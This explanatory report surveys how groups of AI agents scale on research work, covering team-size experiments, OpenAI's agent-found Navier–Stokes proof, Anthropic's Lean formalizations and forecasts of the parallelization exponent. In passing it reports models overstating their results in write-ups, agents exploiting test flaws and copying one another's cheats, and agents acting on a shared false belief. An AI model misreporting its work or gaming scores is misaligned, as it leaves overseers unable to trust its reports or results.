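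Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, estimated how output grows with the number of agents in smaller groups. They trained a model to run organizations in which a chief executive agent hires up to eight specialists. On long tasks, the number of lines of code grew in proportion to *N*^0.41, where *N* is the number of specialists. By this estimate, eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much code as one. The exponent was 0.66 for open-ended tasks, where many strategies can work, and 0.31 for tasks with a single answer or a fixed specification.

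Lines of code are a poor measure of output, since a good programmer may solve a problem with fewer. Zarov and colleagues also point out that *N* leaves out the chief executive. If output were exactly proportional to the organization's full headcount, their method would still give an exponent of about 0.73. Their figures shouldn't be read as the parallelization exponent for research, which concerns populations far larger than eight and discoveries rather than code.

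### The same computing, divided differently

More agents also make more attempts, so a group can improve simply because one attempt turns out well. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) notes that an apparent gain from better organization can come from more search alone. The remedy is a no-communication control, in which the same number of agents work in isolation with the same budget and submit only their best result.

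Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, used this control with 100 agents on 12 tasks, including formal mathematics, speeding up code for graphics processors and locating the source of pollution in groundwater. Each agent had 12 hours and could have a program score its work at any time. The agents worked in isolation, in ten separate teams of ten, or as one team of 100. Team members had no assigned roles and shared a forum for posting results. Only the best result from each arrangement counted.

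Ten teams of ten agents outscored 100 isolated agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and the average gain over all 12 was 27 percent. More than half of that average comes from one task, formalizing a theorem, on which the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best isolated agent scored 19.0. Without that task, the average gain is about 12 percent.

The researchers tried larger teams on four tasks. On all four, one team of 100 agents did worse than ten teams of ten and worse than one team of 64. On two, it also did worse than the best of 100 isolated agents.

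To explain why medium-sized teams win, Wang and colleagues use the expected best of several results. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of *M* separate results averages:

*expected best* = μ + σ × *a*(*M*)

Here *a*(*M*) measures the benefit of having more results to choose from. It is 0 for one result, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. On a task called Graph Node Classification, isolated agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5:

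- The best of 100 isolated agents should score 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51, or about 82.
- The best of ten teams should score 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54, or about 92.
- One team of 100 should score only its own average, because there is nothing to choose from.

Teamwork raises the average score, and having several teams preserves most of the benefit of choosing among results. The formula correctly predicted whether teams or isolated agents would score higher on 9 of the 12 tasks. It was less accurate where scores were far from a bell curve, for example because many agents had failed outright.

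The decline from 64 to 100 agents is less certain. Wang and colleagues ran each of the larger team sizes only one to five times, and in the two largest teams the forum's index showed only new and unread posts. Agents may have lost track of some older findings as a result, so a better forum might change the size at which a team becomes too large.

### Fixed budgets for each agent and for the group

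Comparisons of teams of different sizes can fix either the computing budget per agent or the total budget for the team. Fixing the budget per agent tests whether adding agents helps, while fixing the total tests whether it helps to split the work among more agents. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) made both comparisons with teams of up to five agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players have to work out for themselves.

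When each agent had the full allowance of moves, communicating teams of five solved 8.0 percent of the games, compared with 2.2 percent for the best of five isolated agents. It took about 33 isolated agents to match the team of five, and 13 to match a team of three, which solved 4.6 percent. The gain came from only four of the 25 games, and most of the 25 remained unsolved. Teams of five solved one of those four games 65 percent of the time, while none of 64 single agents solved it.

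The teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of isolated agents, because talking didn't count as a move. The extra tokens don't explain the teams' advantage, since isolated groups large enough to match their performance used about four to five times as many tokens as the teams.

In the two games where Park and colleagues made five agents share one agent's allowance, the result reversed, and the team did worse than a single agent with the whole allowance. Each agent needs enough resources to find something worth sharing. Communication had helped in both games, so the choice of games doesn't explain the reversal.

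In a packing problem, the agents built on one another's ideas. They had three hours to write a program that fits irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. One agent proposed placing each piece where it touches the most others, but its own version was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent rebuilt the idea from the first one's message and made it fast enough to search thoroughly. A third also counted contact with the rectangle's walls. The resulting program scored 0.945, while the best of 60 single agents scored 0.883. Park and colleagues ran 20 teams of three, so both sides had 60 agents and the team's advantage didn't come from extra attempts.

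### Why the results differ

Zarov and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. They compared an organization of eight specialists with eight isolated agents plus a model that picked the best of their answers, and with a single agent that had to produce as many tokens as the whole organization. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the organization beat the isolated agents by less than a percentage point. On the benchmarks where it beat an ordinary single agent, the single agent with the longer run achieved about four-fifths of the same gain. The organization's main advantage was speed, as they estimated that it took about a third as long as the longer run.

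Larger organizations weren't consistently better, either. On a benchmark of workplace tasks, the score rose from 21.4 percent for one agent to 30.3 percent with up to two specialists, 34.2 percent with up to four and 37.0 percent with up to eight. On hard mathematical proofs, the score rose from 23.8 percent for one agent to 45.2 percent with up to four specialists, then fell to 39.0 percent with up to eight.

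The type of task may explain part of the difference from the other two studies. Many of the 14 benchmarks are exams, where an agent can't check a partial answer, whereas the agents in the other studies could see their scores improve. Park and colleagues also found no advantage over isolated agents on a set of computing tasks without reliable feedback.

Having a manager may matter too. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager that assigned all the work, teams did worse than isolated agents on the three tasks reported. But the managed workers couldn't talk to one another, while Zarov and colleagues' specialists had a message board.

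Other studies disagree even about whether to divide a fixed budget among agents that never communicate. In *Frontier-Eng* (2026), a single run of 256 steps on engineering problems scored highest, and the best of 16 runs of 16 steps scored 9 percent lower. In *The Weight of Teamwork* (2026), where agents searched for scientific laws, dividing the budget among more independent searches produced the largest gains. Letting five agents exchange partial results brought no clear further improvement, and passing partial results around a ring made the outcome worse. *AIRA_2* (2026) recommends a compromise for AI research agents. Its fitted formula makes the best number of agents proportional to the square root of the total budget, so a developer with four times the budget would run twice as many agents for twice as long.

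These findings are compatible if a single run stalls sooner on some tasks than on others. On Graph Node Classification, isolated agents improved only from 52.0 to 52.7 points between their sixth and twelfth hours, so running a second agent was a better use of the time. On tasks where each improvement builds on a long series of earlier ones, such as the engineering problems, starting again with fresh agents wastes work.

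### What a convincing experiment needs

None of these studies reliably shows how output changes from one agent to 1,000. Zhan and colleagues cover that range but have no isolated agents for comparison. Wang and colleagues include isolated agents but made few runs with large teams. A convincing experiment would need several population sizes, spaced widely enough to show where growth slows, and would compare communicating and isolated agents with equal computing at every size. It would also include a single long run with the same total computing, to show whether dividing the work helped at all. Researchers would score the output with a measure from outside the group, such as a hidden test, because agents that repeat one another's mistakes may also approve them.

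The experiment would also need many repeats. Graph Node Classification scores for teams of ten had a standard deviation of 8.5 points. If scores at other team sizes vary as much, the difference between two sizes would have a standard error of 8.5 points with two runs at each size and 3.8 points with ten. Even with ten runs at each size, a real gain of 5 points could easily go unnoticed.

*A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent* (Wang, 2026) reports average scores of 0.25, 0.24 and 0.21 for populations of 5, 50 and 500. The two runs with a population of 5 differed by 0.09, more than twice the largest gap between those averages, so two runs are too few to tell whether population size affected the score. Even a clear trend would not have been evidence about larger groups of agents, because the members of these populations are plug-ins inside a single agent, each holding four settings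 for a shopping task.

The isolated half of the experiment takes relatively little compute. Wang and colleagues estimated the best result among a given number of isolated agents by averaging over all subsets of that size from one pool of runs, so 1,000 isolated runs would cover every size up to 1,000. A communicating group must be run again in full for each repeat. Ten repeats with 1,000 agents working for 12 hours would take 120,000 agent-hours, about 25 times as many as the largest pandoc run.

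## Autumn 2026: large groups of agents doing research

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A group of about 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours, using at most about 880,000 agent-hours. The group was nearly ten times as large as the biggest group that rebuilt pandoc. It is an example of a research collective, a large group of AI agents that work on research problems, share results and have some way of checking them.

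### The problem and the missing step

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians didn't know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, a breakdown they call a singularity. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

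According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents proved that a fluid at rest can develop a singularity when a smooth outside force acts on it. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward, getting longer and thinner. It speeds up without limit as it shrinks, but its energy stays finite.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the agents' approach to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had built solutions from an infinite series of well-behaved layers that produced a singularity when combined. Each layer needed only a smooth outside force, but the combined force could be rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. People had supplied the question and the general strategy, and the agents' main contribution was apparently to get past this obstacle.

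### How OpenAI ran the groups

OpenAI's researchers made many of the decisions about who worked on what:

1. On September 1, they started groups of agents on all the open Millennium problems and a few other important ones. Agents could send messages within their own group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet.
2. They gave separate groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. Some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others tried to construct a breakdown.
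3. Nearly 100 agents worked on an easier problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction). In about 50 hours, they found a singularity there.
4. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and included the Euler result in their prompts. During the effort, they also switched the agents to a newer version of the model, which was still in training.
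5. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and wrote new prompts based on them. The group that found the solution had received such prompts.
6. On September 5, that group had a proof. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

Dan Roberts, an OpenAI researcher quoted in TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), compared the fifth step to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups". Ideas moved freely within a group, but researchers arranged the exchange between groups.

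The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, so most of the output was each agent's own work. On the other problems, they sent one message for every 77,000 tokens. The Navier–Stokes agents communicated more often for the amount they wrote, but this doesn't show that communication caused their success.

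OpenAI's announcement leaves out much of what someone would need to copy the method. It doesn't say how the 10,000 agents divided the work, whether any had special roles, or how many others received a typical message. It also doesn't say what made an idea "useful" enough for Codex to pass on, or whether a person reviewed Codex's choices. Large groups can develop some organization without assigned roles, though it isn't necessarily sound. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents that formed a fragile hierarchy in 2026 and acted on a shared false belief.

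The announcement also does not state the cost. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put it in the "millions of dollars", and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million.

Credit for the result is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University has questioned whether OpenAI benefited from his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work but can't rule out that anonymized data from Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of its products helped improve its models.

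### Did it take 10,000 agents?

Nobody has reported a run on the same problem with fewer agents, so the benefit of having 10,000 is unmeasured. OpenAI says its groups varied in size, and some smaller ones may have tried the same problem, but it doesn't report their sizes or how much progress they made.

The Euler result took about 100 agents and 50 hours, or at most 5,000 agent-hours. The Navier–Stokes run could have used up to 176 times as many. Its problem was also harder, and its agents had the Euler result and other groups' ideas to build on and, by the end, a better model. Any of these differences could have mattered more than the extra agents.

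The agents were also copies of one model, and such copies tend to have similar ideas, so 10,000 of them may have explored far fewer than 10,000 approaches. OpenAI encouraged its groups to try different approaches, but it hasn't published how many they tried or how much those approaches overlapped.

A later result shows that using a very large group isn't the only way to make progress, at least once a first proof exists. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on November 20. They had heavy help from AI and could read OpenAI's published proof, so their success doesn't show that a small group could have found the first solution.

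Measuring the benefit of larger groups would require comparing groups of several sizes with equal computing. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI would also have to use the September version of its model and a copy of the internet from before the announcement, so that no agent could look up the proof. An unsolved problem would avoid this difficulty, but the experiment would show nothing about the effect of group size if every group failed.

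### Thirty thousand theorems

Anthropic had already used a team of agents on a different kind of mathematical project, the first translation of the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, with help from Richard Taylor on one step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how Claude agents working in parallel translated the proof in eleven days in August 2026. The Lean version contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code.

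The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that stores the project as a graph of "cards". Each card states one theorem, and links show which theorems depend on which. Agents wrote the statements, checked one another's statements, and proved the theorems. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the final theorem. The agents also adapted code from two earlier human projects and built on Lean's library of mathematics.

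This arrangement deals with one of the main ways errors spread. In the invented group that studied medicines, other agents built on a misread table because they couldn't check it. On Prove2Me, an agent can use a proved theorem without trusting whoever proved it, because a computer has checked the proof. An agent may waste its own time on faulty reasoning, but that reasoning can't enter the graph as a proved result.

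But Lean can't stop agents from trying to prove something false. An agent could write a card whose statement was subtly wrong, and others might spend days on it. Other agents therefore usually checked whether a statement was true before work on it started, and Anthropic says this caught several false ones early. Agents also corrected each other's plans. On the third day, one planned a proof around the claim that certain series have coefficients with bounded denominators. Another pointed out that they don't, and the first checked the argument before agreeing and dropping its plan, which is a better response to criticism than simple agreeableness.

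The agents were much worse at estimating how long things would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a theorem by the mathematician Barry Mazur. They finished it that evening. The day before, an agent had found that another had underestimated a lemma, labeling it a few days' work when its proof relied on a result expected to take months. A proof checker doesn't help with such estimates, which affect what a group works on first.

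The agents also had an unusually good guide in a published account of Wiles' argument. They had to fill in an enormous number of details and sometimes find a different approach, but they didn't have to discover why the theorem was true.

### Sixty agents and an unexpected result

In a smaller, more exploratory project in August, Anthropic had Claude work on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with consequences for how often prime numbers occur. TechSpot reports that 60 Claude agents examined different approaches and checked the work. Human researchers gave no detailed mathematical guidance and mostly told the model to "keep going".

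The agents didn't prove the hypothesis, but they found a new result in number theory. Claude offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Anthropic says that two of its mathematicians examined how the result related to earlier work, while Claude and another employee wrote a version in Lean so that a computer could confirm the logic. People still had to judge whether the result mattered. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, thought it did. He said the problem had needed a new idea and this seemed to be one.

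Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. According to Williams, Alpöge published the proof only as 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs within about a day. The mathematicians expect to need months to work out what ideas it contains.

These projects differed in their problems and conditions, so comparing them can't show how much the number of agents contributed. The best measurements of what sharing adds still come from much smaller groups, such as the teams of ten that Wang and colleagues compared with isolated agents.

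### A weaker record on AI research

An AI developer would gain most from a research collective that could improve AI itself, but agents have done less well at this kind of work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave two models thousands of dollars each for experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

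Kirgis and colleagues tested more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the questions' original authors rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, but the agents could evidently build and run the experiments and fell short in other parts of research.

Google DeepMind has looked at its overall progress instead of single tasks. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that the company had seen no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt, the company's internal index of model capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the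 company attributed this to more computing power and investment in its organization.

In an interview that The News International reported on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. His remark was general and came without a published measurement, whereas the October report relies on an index and a count of code changes. He could still be right, since a speed-up that began in the autumn would barely have shown up in figures published in October.

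According to these findings, writing code faster hasn't automatically made the whole process faster. None of them compares groups of different sizes, so they don't show that a large collective would fail at AI research.

### A proof is easier to check than an idea

A computer can check a proof, but no program can reliably tell whether a research direction is worth following. This difference matters more as a group grows, because someone or something has to pick the good results out of everything the agents produce.

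Suppose 10,000 agents each submit one result, and 10 of the results are right. A reviewer accepts 99 percent of the right results but also 5 percent of the wrong ones. It will accept about 10 right results and 500 wrong ones, so only 2 percent of the accepted results are right. In general:

*share of accepted results that are right* = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the share of submissions that are right, *s* is the share of right ones that the reviewer accepts, and *f* is the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula. A million agents would produce 1,000 right results, but the reviewer would also accept about 50,000 wrong ones. At least half of the accepted results would be right only if the reviewer accepted no more than about one in a thousand of the wrong ones.

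With Lean, *f* is practically zero for proofs, so one valid proof among 10,000 attempts is easy to pick out. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement means what mathematicians intended, as Quanta Magazine points out, but they can do that without following the proof.

Automatic checking also helps before a project starts, when the model is being trained. Developers can have a model repeatedly attempt tasks that a program marks as passed or failed. TechSpot notes that this is harder where there is no clear right answer. A model may therefore be better at proofs than at choosing research questions partly because it has had more useful practice at proofs.

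Some mathematical problems benefit more than others. The Decoder reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, a system that searches for proofs in Lean, succeeded mostly in areas where Lean's library was well developed and problems broke down into manageable parts. A group of agents can divide such parts among themselves and check each one, but they can't yet do this with a problem that needs a new theory before anyone can identify its parts.

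AI research falls in between. An experiment produces a score, so agents can compare two training methods without asking a person. But each comparison may require training a model, which is slow and expensive, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Agents can also raise a score by exploiting flaws in the test, and other agents can pick up the habit. Someone still has to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean. Epoch AI's models exaggerated their findings even though they had scores to work with, so other agents that relied on their write-ups would have started from false premises.

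Still, the difference in checking may not explain the whole gap between the mathematics and the AI research. OpenAI's agents ran on a model more capable than GPT-6 Astra and used millions of dollars' worth of computing, roughly a thousand times the budget in Epoch AI's test. OpenAI also pursued several problems at once and concentrated on the one that looked most promising, whereas Epoch AI's models had to solve the task they were given.

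## What the simulations can and cannot show about AI research organizations

OpenAI put about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, but nobody knows how much more they achieved than 1,000 would have. Forecasters of AI progress need to estimate the effect of adding researchers, because a company may soon be able to run far more AI researchers than it has ever employed human ones. Many assume that research output grows as *N*^λ, where *N* is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) is the parallelization exponent. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. Forecasters normally set it below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results.

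When N is large, small differences in λ matter a great deal. For 10,000 equally able researchers:

| λ | Speed of progress compared with one researcher |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 times |
| 0.4 | 40 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times |
| 0.7 | 630 times |
| 0.75 | 1,000 times |
| 1 | 10,000 times |

A company that expected an exponent of 0.7 and got 0.4 would overestimate its speed nearly 16-fold.

### Where the exponent comes from

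The idea comes from the economics of growth. Many models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialized countries contradicts this, and proposed a modified model. In the version that AI forecasters now use, research drives technology like this:

*rate of progress* = *c* × *N*^λ × *A*^(1−γ)

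Here *A* is the level of technology, *c* is a constant, and γ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call the duplication behind a low λ the "stepping on toes" effect. It can be accidental, as when two researchers separately find the same improvement in inkjet printing, or deliberate, as when firms race for a patent. They applied the exponent to research spending instead of headcount and estimated it from three figures:

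λ = *return on research* × *research share of output* / *productivity growth*

With a return of 30 percent, a share of 2.2 percent and productivity growth of 1.25 percent a year, λ is about 0.5. They treat this as a lower bound because the first two figures are cautious. They distrust an earlier estimate of about 0.2, partly because it relies on patent counts.

None of this is about AI agents. Copies of a model inside one company have no reason to race one another for a patent, which would raise λ, but they are more likely than two rival engineers to have the same idea, which would lower it.

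### Current values for AI researchers

Forecasters have mostly borrowed or guessed a value. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes 0.75 from earlier economic research. The model described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) uses about 0.5 for parallel coding work, and its developers say only some of their parameter values are based on data.

Historical data can't easily settle the matter, because λ and γ are hard to tell apart. If output per researcher falls as a field grows, the researchers may be duplicating work, or the remaining ideas may be harder to find. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, data for the whole economy imply a γ of 3.1 if λ is 1, and 2.4 if λ is 0.75. The ratio of λ to γ hardly changes, and a period of steady growth reveals only that ratio. The measurements are also rough. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*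 describes using the number of published papers on language processing as a stand-in for the number of researchers.

Some questions can be answered with the ratio alone, without a separate value of λ. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or people. One of the two conditions for this is that the efficiency of AI models grows faster than the research effort behind it. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale the ratio is 1.07, barely above the required 1, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. But this estimate is based on staff that slightly more than doubled each year, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a sudden jump to 10,000 researchers.

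The published exponents also differ in meaning. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies λ to labor and research computing combined, so the exponent describes what happens when both grow together. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, gives labor its own exponent. The note's ranges, described there as "basically educated guesses", put this exponent between about 0.1 and 0.35. With computing held fixed, 10,000 times as much labor would then speed up research by a factor of only 2 to 25.

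The choice matters more in some forecasts than in others. *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* reports that lowering the exponent from 0.7 to 0.1 in an influential 2023 model delayed full automation by about five years on the model's best-guess settings, and by two on faster ones. In METR's model, the relative weight of labor and computing barely changes the forecast date, because both grow quickly.

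### One exponent for every size?

If λ is constant at 0.4, a laboratory of 1,000 average researchers makes progress only 16 times as fast as one of them working alone, which seems far too low. Going from 100 to 1,000 researchers multiplies the speed by 2.5, which is easier to believe.

For very large groups, the danger is overestimating progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that under the usual formula, progress can be arbitrarily fast if enough researchers join at once. A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers arrive, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over.

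Speedups measured in a small group of agents can greatly overestimate how fast a large group would work. Suppose a project takes one agent 100 hours. Experiments that must run one after another take 10 of those hours, and the other 90 hours of work can be split evenly among any number of agents. Ten agents would finish in 19 hours, about 5.3 times as fast as one agent, and 5.3 is roughly 10 raised to the power 0.72. Using the same exponent for 10,000 agents gives a speedup of about 770, but the speedup can't exceed 10 because the experiments still take 10 hours.

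Trammell calls anything that raises such a ceiling "parallelization technology". Examples are a simulator that lets engineers test changes side by side, or software that coordinates a team of agents. The usual forecasts still hold if this technology keeps pace with the growing number of researchers, but if it lags, an explosion of progress may come more slowly or not at all.

Tadepalli objects instead that the standard model assumes a company can make up for less able researchers by having more of them. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is wrong, running more agents can't make up for a weaker model.

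### Why a simulated society doesn't supply λ

To estimate λ, researchers need a measure of progress, groups of several sizes, and work that every group does under comparable conditions. Smallville, Project Sid's villages and Emergence World each lack at least two of these. The studies that varied population size, such as those on conventions, measured whether agents agreed and on what. Once every agent uses the same name for an object, adding a thousand more can't achieve anything further, so there is no output to compare with N.

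The time a simulated group needs to reach agreement isn't a substitute for measuring research work itself. Reaching agreement is only one part of working together, and nobody knows what share of a research project's time it would take. A group might spend a whole day agreeing on a file format and then work for a month without having to agree on anything else.

The experiments with real tasks come closer, but they haven't produced a usable figure either. Zarov and colleagues' exponent of 0.41 is for lines of code written by at most eight specialists. Zhan and colleagues tested up to 1,024 agents, but those agents were rebuilding an existing program, so they always had a finished example to run. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated laboratories that worked in parallel and shared their papers reached performance milestones sooner than one laboratory did, but they repeated some of one another's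 work and cost $280 instead of $92. With three laboratories, an exponent of 0.4 means a 1.6-fold speed-up and 0.7 means a 2.2-fold one, a difference that ordinary variation between runs could easily hide.

### Comparing the two settings

A simulation could still be informative about how a research collective behaves, depending on how similar the two are. The last column of the table shows the error someone would likely make by judging a collective's performance from a typical simulated society.

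| Feature | Simulated societies | Research collectives | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared goal | Mostly separate goals for each character | One problem or a set of related ones | Too low |
| External check on results | Rare | A proof checker or test score for some work | Too low where checks exist |
| Assigned structure | Some roles, but agents mostly choose what to do | Often a manager or human researchers who divide the work | Could be either |
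| Common memory | Mostly each agent's own | Shared code, notes and results | Could be either |
| Computing per agent | A few model calls per action | Hours or days of reasoning | Too low |
| Experiments | Instant and almost free | Slow, and dependent on scarce chips | Too high |
| Model capability | Often small or older models | The strongest a company has | Too low |
| Duration | Minutes to weeks | Days to months | Too high |

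Management structure and shared memory can each help or hurt. A manager can stop two agents from doing the same job. But in Xie and colleagues' teams, a false claim that started with the supervisor reached every agent, and in Wang and colleagues' experiment, managed workers did worse than isolated ones. Shared notes spread mistaken results as fast as useful ones. A simulation with neither managers nor shared memory leaves out these benefits and harms.

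Duration raises the estimate because some problems take time to appear. Emergence World's Claude agents went nine days without a flagged deception, and a research project could easily last longer than the 15-day run.

For AI research, the row on experiments may matter most. The developers of the AI Futures model expect further automation of coding to matter less and less once a project runs short of computing power for experiments. An agent in Minecraft can find out whether a tool works by trying it, but an agent testing a training method on a large model may have to wait weeks for the result, along with every colleague whose plans depend on it. Mathematics has much less of this problem, which is another reason to be cautious about applying the Navier–Stokes result to AI research. The developers also point out that a project with abundant labor could shift toward research that needs fewer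 experiments, so a shortage of computing power may slow research less than it now seems.

### The case for transfer

A research agent is still a program that sends a limited amount of text to a language model and acts on the answer. Smallville's villagers and the members of Wang and colleagues' teams had very different jobs, but what both did depended on the text the software gave the model.

Simulated societies and AI research organizations can run on the same models, with the same errors and the same tendency to follow a majority. Giving the agents research work doesn't make their errors independent. Trammell, who is generally optimistic about automated research, calls this a severe limitation at present and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

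A company can run a small simulation thousands of times to see how often its agents come to accept a false result, but repeating a 10,000-agent project even a hundred times would cost too much. The simulations can show that a failure is possible and which conditions make it more likely, but not how often it would occur in the real project.

### The case against transfer

In most social simulations, an agent does well if its behavior is plausible. An agent playing a villager can praise a plan, promise to help and then forget, and the scene still looks like village life. Agents whose work a program marks as passed or failed may behave quite differently. Moltbook's agents ignored expert questions, and their behavior alone gave little reason to expect that thousands of agents could find a famous proof a few months later.

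AI agents doing research may also coordinate much more easily than the simulated characters did, or than people do. Trammell notes that new copies can start with identical knowledge of a project, without years of training, and can exchange code and experiment logs directly. Trammell also says developers should eventually be able to train copies to think differently from one another, which would weaken the argument from shared errors. Today's copies, however, are less varied than a human team.

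Successes in these simulations are no better a guide to AI research organizations than failures are. Agents in Project Sid's Minecraft villages divided up their work, but this doesn't show that agents would divide research work well enough. An extra farmer in Minecraft does almost no harm, while two agents that unknowingly run the same large experiment could waste a good part of a project's budget.

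The case for applying a simulation's findings to AI research organizations is fairly strong when the finding is about how a model responds to what it reads, because researchers can reproduce the same kind of prompt in both settings. The case is weak when the finding is an amount, such as a success rate or a speed, because amounts depend on nearly everything listed in the table.

### Which lessons carry over

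Two findings should apply to almost any research collective. Agreement among copies of one model is poor evidence that they are right, so a result that 1,000 copies agree on still needs an outside check. A false entry in an official record can mislead agents for days, as it did when Emergence World's survivors prepared for Lux.

Other findings apply only under certain conditions:

- A large group may fail to agree on a shared format if its members have to settle it by watching one another. A manager or a line in the project's instructions can settle it for them, and some recent models reliably follow even a slim majority.
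- Agents may copy a cheat if they can read one another's code and honest work often fails. That describes a lot of difficult research, so this warning is more relevant than most. It matters less if hidden tests catch the cheats and the agents never see them.
- Agents may divide work sensibly without a manager if they can see what the others are doing and the work comes in separate parts. Much of a long formal proof does. The search for a new theory may not.
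- One model's arbitrary preferences may spread through a mixed group if no test shows which option is better.

Exact thresholds and rankings from the simulations don't apply to AI research organizations. The share of stubborn agents needed to overturn a convention varies with the model and even with the word used as the convention, so it can't predict how many mistaken agents would overturn a correct research result. Emergence World's survival rates don't show which model would run the best laboratory, and the spread of a religion among 500 agents isn't evidence that 500 agents could develop a scientific theory.

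### An experiment that would connect them

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger populations of agents the same well-defined research problem and measuring how much progress they make in a fixed period. The suggested problem is making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. Researchers could see at what population size additional agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools change that size.

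Trammell warns that such an experiment has to separate the cost of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem. One way to do this is to fix a milestone instead of a period. Suppose every group starts from the same program and works until training takes half as long. All the groups then face the same increase in difficulty, so under the growth formula the time they need is:

*T* = *K* / *N*^λ

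where *K* is the same for every group. If one agent takes 240 hours and 100 agents take 24, λ is 0.5. A fixed period would mix the two effects, because larger groups would spend more of it on harder problems. With a λ of 0.75 and a γ of 2.4, a group 100 times as large works 32 times as fast at any given level of difficulty, but after a long fixed period it would have got only about four times as far.

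Testing a wide range of sizes also makes the estimated exponent less sensitive to measurement error. Between 1 agent and 1,000, an exponent of 0.4 gives a 16-fold speed-up and 0.7 gives a 126-fold one. Even if the measured speed-up were wrong by a factor of two, the estimated exponent would be off by only 0.1. If the exponent fell as the groups grew, the researchers would be seeing the ceiling Trammell expects.

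Researchers would need to run the experiment in two versions, one in which each additional agent brings its own chips for experiments and one in which the whole group shares a fixed number of chips. The first version gives an exponent for labor and computing together. The second gives an exponent for labor alone, which is the figure a company needs if it can get more agents but not more chips.

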